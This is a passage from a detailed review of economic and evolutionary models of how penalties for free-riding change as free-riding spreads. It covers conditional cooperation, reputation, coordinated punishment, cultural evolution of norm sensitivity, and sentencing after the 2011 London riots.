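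Even in the falling case, the penalty in this example, (2/3)/(1 + √n), drops only from 0.67 to 0.33, so the last remaining contributor would still gain a good deal of honour. A falling penalty also does not guarantee a tipping point. With this distribution, Bénabou and Tirole find more than one equilibrium only if people weight reputation more than 1.5 times as heavily as their own concern for contributing.

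The penalty can grow as free-riding spreads if some people have an excuse for not contributing. Suppose that concern is evenly spread and a tenth of people are unable to contribute, but observers cannot tell who they are. If a tenth of the others choose to free-ride, the penalty is only 0.26, because most non-contributors have a genuine excuse. It rises to 0.45 if half of the others free-ride. Forced contributions have the opposite effect, because they make contributing less admirable. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect stigma to dominate for crime, since having no criminal record brings little honour, and honour to dominate for heroic acts such as donating an organ.

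Corneo's *The Theory of the Open Shop Trade Union Reconsidered* (working paper 1995, journal article 1997) had already applied similar reasoning to trade unions. Booth had assumed that the reputation workers gain by joining grows with membership. Corneo derived that reputation from what joining reveals about a worker, and found that it need not grow.

The result depends on how workers value their rank, meaning how altruistic they appear compared with others. If they care mainly about not ranking near the bottom, which Corneo calls the "conformist" case, the penalty for staying out of the union shrinks as more workers stay out. If they care mainly about ranking near the top, the "elitist" case, the penalty grows as more workers stay out. Traxler and Spichtig's two references thus support a declining sanction only under particular conditions, and neither gives a reason for it to fall to zero.

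Second-order free-riding is a minor problem for reputational penalties, because thinking less of someone takes little effort and avoiding an unreliable partner is usually in a person's own interest. Bénabou and Tirole add that the same model can describe self-image, because people judge their own character partly by what they remember doing.

### Safety in numbers

Confronting a free-rider alone may be burdensome or dangerous. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model the evolution of punishment in groups of 18 and assume that punishing is less of a burden when others join in.

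Potential punishers first signal, at a cost to themselves, that they are willing to punish. If enough others also signal, they contribute and punish anyone who does not contribute. Otherwise they free-ride and punish nobody. When m people punish a free-rider, each bears a cost of k/mᵃ, where a is greater than 1. In the main example, a is 2 and k is 1.5 times the cost of contributing. If contributing costs 1, punishing a free-rider would cost a lone punisher 1.5, but would cost four punishers about 0.09 each, or 0.38 in total.

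Suppose that punishment requires four people and that every contributor is willing to take part. A free-rider in a randomly formed group of 18 then faces the full penalty if at least four of the other 17 members contribute, and no penalty otherwise. The sanction function is the full penalty multiplied by the probability of punishment, which is 99% when half the population free-rides but falls to 45% when 80% do and 8% when 90% do.

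Boyd and colleagues find that a population without punishers is stable if nobody can gain by punishing alone. A mixture of punishers and non-punishers can also be stable, because some groups contain just enough punishers for punishment to work. If one of them stopped, punishment would end and so would the cooperation it sustains. Each punisher's share of the benefits can therefore outweigh what they lose by punishing.

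Second-order free-riders, who contribute when they expect punishment but never punish, can enter this population. They replace the non-punishers and leave the share of punishers about the same. Punishers can spread even when they are rare, if group members are slightly related and cooperation is productive enough. The main objection is that this conclusion depends on who can punish, as *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) argues.

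Huang and colleagues study conditional punishers, who always contribute but punish free-riders only if their group contains enough members who punish unconditionally. In a group with one free-rider, one unconditional punisher, two conditional punishers and one contributor who never punishes, the free-rider is fined 3 units if one unconditional punisher is enough to bring in the conditional ones, but only 1 unit if three are needed. When all three punishers act, the cost to each also falls from 0.7 to 0.23.

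Huang and colleagues calculated the share of possible starting populations in which cooperation survives. The share was 62.3% when conditional punishers needed one unconditional punisher before they would punish, and 44.0% when they needed three. Without conditional punishers it was 51.5%, although this figure covers mixtures of three types of player instead of four. When the threshold is high, conditional punishers mostly behave like second-order free-riders, and they can make cooperation less likely.

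In these models of conformist punishment, people punish a free-rider more when others punish more. The penalty then depends on both n and what contributors expect of one another. With the same share of free-riders, one society may punish severely because everyone expects support, while another may not punish at all.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A finding that sanctions weaken as free-riding spreads would fit any of these explanations. The shape of the decline is more informative. The following table uses the examples above and expresses each penalty as a percentage of its level when nobody free-rides:

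| Share of free-riders | Fewer punishers | Overstretched enforcers | Common seems less wrong | Reputation, few very selfish people | Safety in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 40 | 92 | 67 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 59 | 99 |
| 75% | 25 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 65 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 0 | 51 | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, so researchers are unlikely to identify an explanation from the curve in field data alone. Direct interventions would be more conclusive.

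If enforcers are overstretched, hiring more of them or announcing whom they will punish first should increase compliance even if nobody's moral views change. The number of violators also matters more than their share. In a town twice as large, with the same number of enforcers and the same percentage of free-riders, each free-rider should face half the risk of punishment once the enforcers are at capacity.

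Sanctions might weaken as free-riding spreads because fewer contributors remain to punish it, or because common behaviour seems less wrong. An outside observer with a fixed power to punish can help to distinguish these explanations, since the observer should become more lenient only if the second is true.

Reputation could produce the same leniency, so the observer also needs information about the free-rider. If many earlier decisions have already shown the person's character, one more act of free-riding should matter much less for reputation, but this should not change whether the act itself seems wrong. If other people cannot see contributions, the social part of the reputational penalty should disappear, while guilt should remain.

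Testing for safety in numbers requires varying how many people punish while holding the number of contributors constant. Punishing more only because others do is conformist punishment. If people respond to the number of contributors even when they know nobody else will punish, their punishment is norm-enforcing, and the burden of punishing alone cannot explain their response.

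## Whether evolution favours conditional cooperators

When the penalty for free-riding weakens as free-riding spreads, people who are moderately sensitive to norms become conditional cooperators. This does not explain why a society should contain many such people, since parents could instead raise children who care intensely about norms or who ignore them. Evolutionary models can explain it if moderate sensitivity brings people more success than either extreme and therefore spreads.

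Traxler and Spichtig use the indirect evolutionary approach, which they trace to work by the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in the early 1990s. In this approach people inherit a preference, here their norm sensitivity θ, and choose their behaviour based on it, whereas in a simpler evolutionary model they inherit the behaviour itself, such as free-riding. Preferences that lead to more successful behaviour become more common in the next generation. The new mix of preferences changes the share of free-riders, which changes the penalty for free-riding and therefore how successful each behaviour is.

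Inheritance in this model is cultural. Families and peers pass on norms through upbringing, and are more likely to pass on a level of sensitivity that has brought people success. A contributor's success is −c, where c is the cost of contributing, and a free-rider's is −s(n), where s(n) is the penalty.

Norm sensitivity affects what people choose but has no direct effect on their success. Two free-riders do equally well even if one feels far guiltier than the other. Someone with θ = 1 weighs the penalty by exactly how much it reduces success, and therefore always takes the more successful action. Suppose contributing reduces success by 1. A person with θ = 0.5 free-rides even when the penalty is 1.5, and a person with θ = 2 contributes even when the penalty is only 0.6. Both would have done better by taking the other action.

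### One social environment

To follow a whole distribution of sensitivities over time, Traxler and Spichtig borrow a method that the biologist Russell Lande developed in 1976 for traits such as body size. Norm sensitivity follows a bell curve. In each generation, successful people count for more in working out the new average. Upbringing then restores the bell shape around that new average, with the same spread as before. If w(θ) is the success of a person with sensitivity θ, w̄ is the average success in the population and θ̄ is the mean sensitivity, the mean changes by

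Δθ̄ = average of [w(θ) × (θ − θ̄)] / w̄

The mean rises if people of above-average sensitivity do better than the rest. Success here depends only on whether a person contributes, so for a bell curve with variance σ² the formula reduces to

Δθ̄ = σ² × φ × (s(n) − c) / w̄

where φ is the height of the curve at the cooperation threshold. Contributors are more sensitive than free-riders, so the mean rises when the penalty exceeds the cost of contributing and falls when the cost exceeds the penalty. It moves slowly if few people are close to the threshold, because a small shift in sensitivity then changes few people's behaviour.

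In the running example with a cost of 1, about 7% of people free-ride in the cooperative state and bear a penalty of 3.71, so contributors are ahead by 2.71. If everyone also has a baseline success of 10, which keeps the average positive, mean sensitivity rises from 1 to about 1.02 in one generation. Free-riding then becomes slightly rarer, the penalty grows, and mean sensitivity rises again.

Contributors and free-riders do equally well only where s(n) = c. With the penalty 4(1 − n) and a cost of 1, that happens when 75% of people free-ride. Everyone's success is then −1, and nothing pushes the mean up or down. But Traxler and Spichtig prove that such a mixed state is never stable. If chance makes one generation a little more sensitive and free-riding falls to 70%, the penalty rises to 1.2. Contributors now do better and sensitivity keeps rising. If free-riding instead increases to 80%,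 the penalty drops to 0.8, free-riders do better, and sensitivity falls until nobody contributes. (In the running example people are so alike that the 75% state would not last even within one generation. The standard deviation of θ would have to be at least about 1.3, instead of 0.5.)

Universal free-riding, by contrast, is stable from one generation to the next, because any individuals who contribute do worse than free-riders. It is the only possible outcome if the cost of contributing exceeds the penalty for free-riding even when nobody free-rides.

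The mixed state is unstable because the penalty weakens as free-riding spreads. If the penalty rose with free-riding instead, an increase in free-riding would push the penalty above the cost of contributing, contributors would do better than free-riders, and the mixed state would recover. A weakening penalty can explain why individuals contribute conditionally, but it makes it harder to explain why contributors and free-riders coexist for generations.

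Conditional cooperators also have no advantage in a single environment. They behave exactly like unconditional cooperators where most people contribute and like free-riders where most people free-ride, so their flexibility is useful only if they encounter both situations.

### A cooperative and an uncooperative environment

People do encounter both. Some parks are clean and others littered, and colleagues make an effort on some projects and shirk on others. Traxler and Spichtig therefore suppose that the same population sometimes settles in a cooperative state with few free-riders, n_a, and sometimes in an uncooperative state with many, n_b. The static model already allows both states with a single distribution of norm sensitivity.

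Suppose that contributing costs 1, the penalty for free-riding is 1.8 in the cooperative setting and 0.4 in the uncooperative one, and people spend half their time in each:

| Type | Success in the cooperative setting | Success in the uncooperative setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Conditional cooperator | −1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Free-rider | −1.8 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

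Conditional cooperators avoid the heavy penalty where the norm is strong and save the cost of contributing where it is weak. They do best whenever

s(n_a) > c > s(n_b)

The time people spend in each setting affects only the size of conditional cooperators' advantage. If people spent 90% of their time in the cooperative setting, conditional cooperators would score −0.94, unconditional cooperators −1 and free-riders −1.66.

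Conditional cooperators can also keep their advantage despite frequent mistakes. In the equal-odds example, those who misjudged the setting 40% of the time would average −0.98, still slightly better than people who always contribute. Having to find out how others behave could matter more. If doing so lowered their payoff by more than 0.3, always contributing would be the better policy.

These penalties put the cooperation thresholds at 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and 1/0.4, or 2.5. Everyone whose norm sensitivity lies between them is a conditional cooperator. Mean sensitivity now responds to two opposing pressures:

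Δθ̄ = (σ² / w̄) × [p × φ_a × (s(n_a) − c) + (1 − p) × φ_b × (s(n_b) − c)]

Here p is the probability of being in the cooperative setting, and φ_a and φ_b are the heights of the bell curve at the two thresholds. Time in the cooperative setting raises the mean, because free-riders do badly there, and time in the uncooperative setting lowers it. The mean settles where these effects cancel, which requires the penalty to exceed the cost in the cooperative setting and fall short of it in the uncooperative one.

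With a standard deviation of 1, the mean in the example settles at about 1.68. About 13% of people then free-ride in both settings, 66% are conditional cooperators and 20% contribute in both. This resting point is stable if the penalty changes little around each state. Traxler and Spichtig could prove stability only under conditions that are hard to interpret, so they also ran simulations. They typically found two resting points for the mean, and the higher one was always stable.

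The 66% depends on the spread chosen for norm sensitivity, so its closeness to the 61.3% of conditional cooperators in Thöni and Volk's reanalysis means little. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same two penalties, 95% of people would be conditional cooperators and only 2% would free-ride in both settings.

### What happens if selection can remove the other types

Lande's method restores the original spread in every generation, so less successful types never disappear. Under standard replicator dynamics, a type grows when its success is above average and shrinks when below, and nothing brings back a type that has died out. If the three types in the example each start with a third of the population, have a baseline success of 10, and face constant penalties, about 95% of people are conditional cooperators after 100 generations.

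The penalties would change in favour of conditional cooperators. Free-riding in the cooperative setting becomes rarer and brings a larger penalty as unconditional free-riders disappear, while the loss of unconditional cooperators shrinks the penalty in the uncooperative setting. Traxler and Spichtig find that the whole population ends up as conditional cooperators, who contribute in the cooperative setting and free-ride in the other. Their norm sensitivities can still differ, because everyone whose sensitivity lies between the two thresholds behaves the same way.

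Conditional cooperation thus has an advantage under both methods, but the mix of types depends on the method. Replicator dynamics would eliminate unconditional free-riders, who make up one in five people in experiments. Traxler and Spichtig acknowledge that the mix in their main model simply follows from the assumption of constant variance. They defend this assumption by arguing that parents who want to instil a certain sensitivity cannot fully control what their children learn from peers.

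Bisin, Topa and Verdier, in *Cooperation as a Transmitted Cultural Trait*, suggest another source of variety. In their model, parents put effort into passing on their own trait, taking into account what children will pick up from the rest of society. This can keep cooperators in a mixed population in the long run, even under conditions where replicator and indirect evolutionary models would not. The model treats cooperation as a trait people either have or lack, so it helps explain why variety lasts more than why experiments find particular shares of each type.

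The success of conditional cooperators is arguably built into the set-up, because they choose the action that leaves them better off in each setting, so no fixed policy can beat them. The model's contribution is to show that the declining sanction which makes people conditional can also create the two settings in which being conditional is an advantage. The model does not explain why people keep encountering both settings. Traxler and Spichtig fix the odds of each setting in advance, and suggest that later work could derive them from the range of starting points that lead to each state. If a society stayed in one state for many generations, conditional cooperators would lose their advantage.

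### Evolving thresholds for contributing

Agent-based models, which simulate individuals that each follow a simple rule, do not have to assume that a population settles down before evolution acts on it. In *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, Battu (2021) gives each of 100 agents a threshold. An agent tends to contribute when the number of contributors in the previous round is above its threshold. Every three rounds the agents meet in pairs, and the one with the lower threshold is likely to punish the other, losing a third as much as the punished agent does.

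Agents also copy more successful agents, so thresholds that bring high payoffs spread. The thresholds were initially distributed evenly between 1 and 100. When contributing reduced an agent's payoff by 1 unit and being punished reduced it by 3, the average threshold fell to 8.5, so most agents would contribute even if few others did. When being punished reduced the payoff by 0.9 units, the average fell to 17.0. When agents had half as many opportunities to punish, the averages were 14.4 with the larger punishment and 31.8 with the smaller one.

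In a 2023 successor, Battu replaced this punishment with a psychic cost that free-riders bear without anyone having to impose it. The probability that an agent contributes is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (contributors in the last round − own threshold)))

where a higher β makes agents follow their thresholds more strictly. At β = 2, an agent with a threshold of 40 contributes with a probability of 88% after a round with 41 contributors, 50% after a round with 40, and 12% after a round with 39. A free-rider then bears

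psychic cost = number of contributors × contribution cost × personal sensitivity

Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1. The penalty rises with the number of contributors, so it is a declining sanction in terms of free-riders.

In Traxler and Spichtig's model, norm sensitivity guides behaviour but doesn't directly alter success. In the 2023 model, it instead lowers a free-rider's success and plays no part in the decision to contribute, which depends only on the threshold and the previous round. Contributing spreads in the 2023 model because agents copy others who have escaped the penalty, not because they want to avoid guilt.

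The simulations gave 100 agents an endowment of 10 units each, multiplied contributions by 1.5, and ran for 20,000 generations with 30 repetitions. Contribution costs ranged from 0.1 to 1 and initial cooperation from 0 to 50%. Stable cooperation emerged when many agents contributed at the start and the contribution cost was low. The average threshold ended at 36 when the cost was 0.1 and at 56 when it was 0.5. Average sensitivity was about 0.4 at low cost and 0.8 at high cost. Noise made little difference unless β was close to zero, where agents in effect contribute or not with equal probability.

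The role of the contribution cost is puzzling. An agent who free-rides keeps c, but loses the share of its own contribution that would have come back to it. With a multiplier h and N agents, the net saving is c × (1 − h/N), or 0.985c in these simulations. If the formula uses the number of contributors as a count, free-riding lowers an agent's payoff whenever

sensitivity × number of contributors > 1 − h/N = 0.985

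The penalty for free-riding and the saving from it both grow in proportion to the contribution cost, so the cost does not affect which is larger. For an agent with a sensitivity of 0.4, three contributors among 100 agents are enough to make free-riding a losing choice, whether contributing costs 0.1 or 1. With 50 contributors, the penalty is about twenty times the saving. Battu argues that cooperation fails at high cost because free-riders' gains outweigh their penalty, but raising the cost does not change the ratio between the two.

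Reading the number as a share does not help, because the penalty could then never exceed c. Free-riding would be advantageous unless nearly everyone contributed and the free-rider had almost the maximum sensitivity, so high cooperation with an average sensitivity of 0.4 would be hard to explain.

The results probably depend more on the starting level and the copying rule. Thresholds are initially spread evenly between 0 and 100, so about 50 agents have thresholds below 50. If 50 agents contribute at the start, about 50 will therefore contribute in the next round, and if none contribute at the start, usually none will in the next round. Evolution then acts on a population that has roughly kept its initial level of cooperation.

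When the simulation pairs two agents, the one with the lower payoff copies the other with a probability equal to the other's payoff divided by the sum of both payoffs. Suppose contributing costs 0.1 and the free-rider has a sensitivity of 0.5. The free-rider earns less than a contributor whether there are 10 contributors or 50, but the probability that it copies the contributor is 51% with 10 and 57% with 50. Contributors are therefore more likely to be copied when more agents contribute at the start.

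When contributing is costly, the copying rule can give a negative probability. If contributing costs 1 and 50 agents contribute, the same free-rider bears a psychic cost of 25 and ends up with −14.25, while a contributor has 9.75. The formula then gives a probability of −2.17, so in a program that applied it literally, the free-rider would never copy the contributor. At a cost of 0.5, this would happen to free-riders with a sensitivity above about 0.81. Average sensitivity ended near 0.8 when costs were high, but this may be a coincidence, and the program may treat such cases differently. Still, the finding that lower contribution costs favour cooperation is weak evidence about how people respond to costs.

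The 2023 model also uses the number of contributors to represent both what people do and what they approve of, so descriptive and injunctive norms cannot differ in it. The review *Modelling social norms* describes a model by the evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets that separates them. People in that model lose utility when they depart from what they expect others to do, and they lose it separately when they depart from what they think others approve of. They revise both beliefs as they watch their group.

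### Whether a penalty reduces success

Evolutionary economists usually measure success by economic payoffs alone. Traxler and Spichtig also subtract the penalty for free-riding. Otherwise, free-riders would always do better by c, and norm sensitivity would decline in every environment.

They reply that norm-based sanctions and rewards also help determine success, and suggest thinking of the penalty as the objective cost of social disapproval. This is plausible for exclusion, since someone whom others avoid may lose customers, allies or a job. It is less plausible for guilt, which is unpleasant but doesn't by itself make anyone poorer. Yet when they introduce the penalty, they suggest it is best understood as coming from an internalized norm, as guilt does.

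Counting only the penalties that affect success can reverse the result. Suppose that half of each penalty in the two-setting example is guilt, which has no effect on success. The part that does affect success is then 0.9 in the cooperative setting and 0.2 in the uncooperative one. Unconditional cooperators score −1, conditional cooperators −0.6 and free-riders −0.55, so free-riding spreads. Conditional cooperators do better than free-riders only if at least 56% of the penalty affects success.

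A norm can nevertheless survive when only economic payoffs count. *Matching structure and the cultural transmission of social norms* (Mengel, 2008) models a society in which only some people hold a norm of cooperation. People meet in pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each type may meet its own kind more often than by chance. Mengel's 2006 working paper, *A Model of Immigration, Integration and Cultural Transmission of Social Norms*, describes the sanction behind a strict norm as strong internal punishment.

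Separation protects a strict norm because it lets cooperators benefit more from one another. Suppose that cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If people meet at random, those who always cooperate get a payoff 1 lower than those who never do. If a fraction r of all meetings takes place only within each type, cooperators gain an extra 3r from one another. They then do better than those who never cooperate if r exceeds one third, but worse in a more integrated society where r is below one third.

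People with a norm of intermediate strength need less protection from exploitation than people with a strict norm. Traxler and Spichtig explain that norm-sensitive people in this model stop cooperating when insensitive people become common, so others cannot keep exploiting them. Mengel finds that intermediate norms can survive in various settings, while strict norms need a high degree of separation. When the strength of the norm evolves, cooperation survives either in a divided society with strict norms or in an integrated one with intermediate norms and a mix of types. More integration therefore does not consistently raise or lower cooperation.

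Mengel's result supports the central idea in Traxler and Spichtig's model without counting guilt as a loss of success. In both models, conditional behaviour keeps people from contributing where they would not gain from it. Whether they would gain depends on their partner in Mengel's model and on the state of the whole society in Traxler and Spichtig's.

Conditional cooperation can even evolve without a norm penalty. In Guttman (2013), *On the evolution of conditional cooperation*, people inherit a preference for matching others' contributions at some rate, and only material success determines which rates spread. Matching one for one is the only evolutionarily stable rate, whatever the size of the group, because matching raises what others gain by contributing. In the Zurich game, a token returns 0.4 to a person who gives it alone, but 1.6 if the three other players each match it. The result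 assumes complete information, so it applies less readily to strangers who cannot tell who will match them.

### Who bears the cost of punishing

In Traxler and Spichtig's model, a contributor's success is −c whether or not they help to punish free-riders. If expressing disapproval instead lowered success by 0.1 in the cooperative setting of the earlier example, conditional cooperators who punish would average −0.75, while those who leave it to others would still average −0.7. Evolution would favour this second-order free-riding. As punishers became rarer, the penalty of 1.8 would shrink, and once it fell below 1, free-riding would bring more success than contributing in both settings.

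Traxler and Spichtig answer that they take enforcement as given and ask only which patterns of enforcement would favour conditional cooperation. That is a reasonable limit for a single model, but it means their result explains the spread of conditional cooperators only in societies that already have a way to keep enforcement going.

In Battu's 2021 model, punishment survives even though punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. But a single threshold governs both contributing and punishing, so an agent who readily contributes also readily punishes. Battu bases this link on experiments and field studies in which the people most willing to contribute were also the most willing to punish. Because of the link, agents who contribute but never punish can appear only by chance, so the model does not test whether punishment can last against them.

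In Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, individuals decide separately whether to join a collective action and whether to punish free-riders. At first they care only about material payoffs. The capacity to internalize a norm, so that following it becomes an end in itself, can then evolve and give the norm more weight in their decisions. This is also an indirect evolutionary process, since an inherited trait shapes choices and those choices determine who reproduces.

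Their simulations, summarized in a news release from the National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS, 2017), cover two kinds of collective action. In "us-vs.-nature" situations, a group hunts together or defends itself against predators. In "us-vs.-them" situations, groups compete with each other, for example over territory or trade routes. Norm internalization evolved readily in both.

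Norm internalization evolved much more easily, and changed behaviour more, when groups promoted punishing free-riders. Promoting only participation was not effective. A likely reason is that a person who internalizes a norm of contributing changes only their own behaviour, whereas one who internalizes a norm of punishing also gives everyone else a material reason to contribute.

Intermediate levels of internalization were typically the most common in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, as in Traxler and Spichtig's model. Some simulations also produced small numbers of "oversocialized" individuals, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and "undersocialized" ones, who were immune to norms. But Gavrilets and Richerson describe the resulting cooperation as "instinctive". Their simulations explain why people might come to care about norms and punish at their own expense, but not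 why they contribute only when others do.

Their model also leaves part of the enforcement unexplained, because it assumes that groups promote certain norms from the start. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) objects that this sets the pressure to internalize norms from outside the model. In its own model, people who internalize norms remain a small minority, yet they raise cooperation by strengthening selection between groups. If that is right, a society could sustain a penalty for free-riding even if most of its members were not sensitive to the norm, and the typical member's sensitivity would be a poor guide to how strongly the society enforces the norm.

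## The view that sanctions rise as free-riding spreads

The penalty for free-riding might grow as free-riding spreads, because police forces, courts and tax agencies respond to trouble. Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* as a common pattern in real institutions, which tighten enforcement when more people defect and relax it when most cooperate.

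There are good reasons to expect sanctions to rise as free-riding spreads. An institution can bring in money and staff from elsewhere, so it can keep punishing even when contributors become scarce. Widespread free-riding also gives the people it harms more reason to demand action. Conversely, when hardly anybody needs deterring, punishment is mostly wasted effort, and those who provide it will want to cut back. Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, make this last argument and add that security measures often tighten drastically after terrorist attacks.

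A sanction that rises as free-riding spreads would also make it easier to explain why contributors and free-riders coexist for generations, which is hard to explain in models where the sanction weakens.

Ke and colleagues support their claim mainly with theoretical work, but criminal sentencing offers some direct evidence. In *Does tougher sentencing deter crime?*, Jaitman and Machin (2014) note that sentencing usually gets tougher in response to rising crime. They found that after the London riots of August 2011, courts were almost three times as likely to send rioters straight to custody as similar people who had committed the same offences a year earlier. Rioters' sentences were about two months longer than the earlier average of 13 months.

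Pina-Sanchez, Lightowlers and Roberts, in *Exploring the Punitive Surge*, found that the custody rate for non-domestic burglary, a typical riot offence, rose from 61.3% to 70.7% after the riots. The increase occurred only in courts that handled riot cases, and the rate for robbery stayed stable. Their data omit 39% of Crown Court cases and do not show which burglaries took place during the riots, but the contrast between courts is hard to explain unless the riots led courts to sentence more harshly.

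The harsher sentences probably deterred people. In *Crime deterrence*, Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014) found that riot crimes fell across London in the next six months, even in areas without riots. Other types of crime rose slightly, which they interpret as offenders switching to crimes that carried lighter sentences.

The riots show that formal sanctions can increase quickly after an outbreak of offending. They are weaker evidence that sanctions are harshest where offending is common, because rioting remained rare. An estimated 13,000 to 15,000 people took part, including spectators, and the London riot crimes were concentrated in 1.8% of the city's smallest administrative areas. A sanction that weakens as offending spreads would also be severe when offending is this rare. The expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught as well, which sentencing data do not measure.

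### What happens when the slope is reversed

Suppose the penalty in the running example is s(n) = 1 + 3n, so it rises from 1 when nobody free-rides to 4 when everybody does. The cost of contributing is 1, and nothing else changes.

| Share of free-riders | Rising penalty | Cooperation threshold | Willing to contribute | Willing to contribute under the declining penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 93% |
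| 25% | 1.75 | 0.57 | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 88% | 84% |
| 75% | 3.25 | 0.31 | 92% | 50% |
| 100% | 4 | 0.25 | 93% | 0% |

People become more willing to contribute as others stop. The share who want to free-ride therefore falls as the current share rises, and the two are equal at only one point, about 22%, so there is no tipping point. Even if everyone free-rode at first, the percentage of free-riders would go from 100 to 7, 37, 15, 27 and 19 in successive periods and settle near 22. It swings because the heavy penalty in one period draws in so many contributors that the penalty is too light to keep them all contributing in the next.

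Some cooperation also persists after a rise in cost that would eliminate it under the declining penalty. If the cost increases from 1 to 2.2, free-riding settles at about 45%, compared with 100% in the earlier example. If the penalty had stayed at its original level, 75% would free-ride. Free-riding returns to 22% when the cost returns to 1, so there is no hysteresis.

However, the rising penalty fits conditional cooperation badly. Half the people in this example contribute whatever others do, and 7% never contribute. The remaining 43% contribute only when enough others free-ride. Someone with a norm sensitivity of 0.5, for example, starts contributing once more than a third of the population has stopped. Most people in the experiments do the opposite and give more when others give more. Even the hump-shaped contributors reduce their contributions as others give more only when others' contributions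 are already high.

Sanctions could still rise with free-riding in a society of conditional cooperators if something else, such as a dislike of being exploited, made people less willing to cooperate when others free-ride. The rising sanctions would push them to cooperate more, so they would remain conditional cooperators only if the other motive was stronger.

A rising penalty also requires a budget that grows faster than free-riding. With s(n) = 1 + 3n, an increase in the share of free-riders from 10% to 50% raises the penalty for each from 1.3 to 2.5, so total punishment grows almost tenfold. If an institution divides a fixed amount of punishment among free-riders, as in the basic set-up of *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019), the penalty for each falls as free-riding spreads.

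### Enforcement that builds up over time

In the example above, the penalty adjusts immediately to the number of free-riders. In Ke and colleagues' model, punishment instead builds up while free-riding is high and wears off while it is low. People meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. Without punishment, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, and the cooperator earns S.

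Punishment has an intensity β between 0 and 1. It takes βT away from a defector who exploits a cooperator, and the cooperator receives a share η of that amount as compensation. (If η is negative, the cooperator suffers a loss too, as with collective punishment.) If x is the share of cooperators, which equals 1 − n, cooperating pays better than defecting by

D = x × [1 − (1 − β)T] + (1 − x) × (S + ηβT)

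Two equations then describe how cooperation and punishment change:

- dx/dt = x(1 − x) × D
- dβ/dt = β(1 − β) × (1 − x − kx)

Cooperation spreads when it has a higher payoff than defection. Punishment intensifies when the share of defectors, 1 − x, exceeds k times the share of cooperators, x. The constant k, which Ke and colleagues write as θ, measures how strongly cooperators weaken punishment relative to how strongly defectors increase it.

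Punishment can settle at an intermediate intensity only where these two influences balance, which gives the interior state

x* = 1/(1 + k)

If k is 1, half the population cooperates. If k is 1/9, so that punishment keeps intensifying until only a tenth defect, 90% cooperate. The temptation to defect, T, does not appear in this formula. A larger T increases the punishment needed to hold x at that level, but does not change the level itself.

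The population does not always reach this state. Ke and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, S = −0.6 and k = 1, in which the outcome depends on the compensation share η:

- At 0.2, everyone ends up defecting, although punishment is at its maximum.
- At 0.4, cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn.
- At 0.6, they also cycle, in closed loops whose size depends on the starting point.
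- At 0.8, the population settles with half cooperating and a punishment intensity of 4/9.

The cycles occur because punishment lags behind defection. When defection is widespread, punishment builds up until people cooperate, then wears off, and defection returns. In a prisoner's dilemma this happens when η lies between −S/T and −S/(T − 1), which is between 0.3 and 0.6 here. Below that range universal defection is stable, and above it the interior state is stable.

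Ke and colleagues call the swings inside this range "limit cycles", which normally means cycles that approach a fixed size. But their equations suggest that at η = 0.4 the population moves away from the interior state and toward the extremes, so the swings should grow until the population alternates between nearly everyone cooperating and nearly everyone defecting.

The case in which everyone defects under maximum punishment looks paradoxical for a model of rising enforcement. It occurs because punishment falls only on defectors who meet a cooperator. Taking the loss and the compensation together, punishment favours cooperating by

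βT × [1 − (1 − η)n]

At any given intensity, this amount falls as free-riding spreads unless cooperators receive full compensation. With η = 0.2 and the institution punishing at maximum intensity, the incentive it creates drops from 2 when nobody defects to 0.4 when everybody does. A lone cooperator among defectors loses 0.6, so nobody starts to cooperate.

### Where extra punishment is most effective

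In Perc and Szolnoki's earlier model, fines rise when free-riding spreads, not when it is merely common. Simulated players on a square grid play public goods games with their neighbours. Whenever a free-rider's strategy replaces a contributor's, the other contributors in that player's groups raise the fine they impose by one step. If free-riders fail to spread, the fines gradually fall.

Without punishment, contributors in this model survive only if the game multiplies contributions by more than 3.74. With these responsive fines, they can survive with a multiplier of 2.48 if punishing costs the punisher as much as it costs the free-rider. If it costs the punisher twice as much as it costs the free-rider, contributors again need a multiplier of about 3.74. Punishers appear only along the borders between contributors and free-riders, so the population spends little on punishment.

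Perc and Szolnoki also compared responsive fines with constant ones, starting from a ragged border between contributors and free-riders and a multiplier of 2.8. Contributors took over when fines were responsive, and free-riders took over when they were constant. The advantage of responsive fines may come partly from heavier punishment, because they could rise by several steps while the constant fine stayed at one.

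Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, reached a conclusion that favours stronger sanctions as free-riding spreads. Their largest simulations used a grid of 1,200 by 1,200 players, with opposite edges joined. Each player belonged to five overlapping groups, each consisting of a player and four neighbours. Players tended to copy neighbours who earned more.

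There were four types of player: free-riders, contributors who never punished, conventional punishers who always imposed the same fine, and "norm-responsive" punishers who sometimes doubled both the fine and its cost to themselves. The norm-responsive punishers did this when at least half the group contributed in one version, and when fewer than half did in the other.

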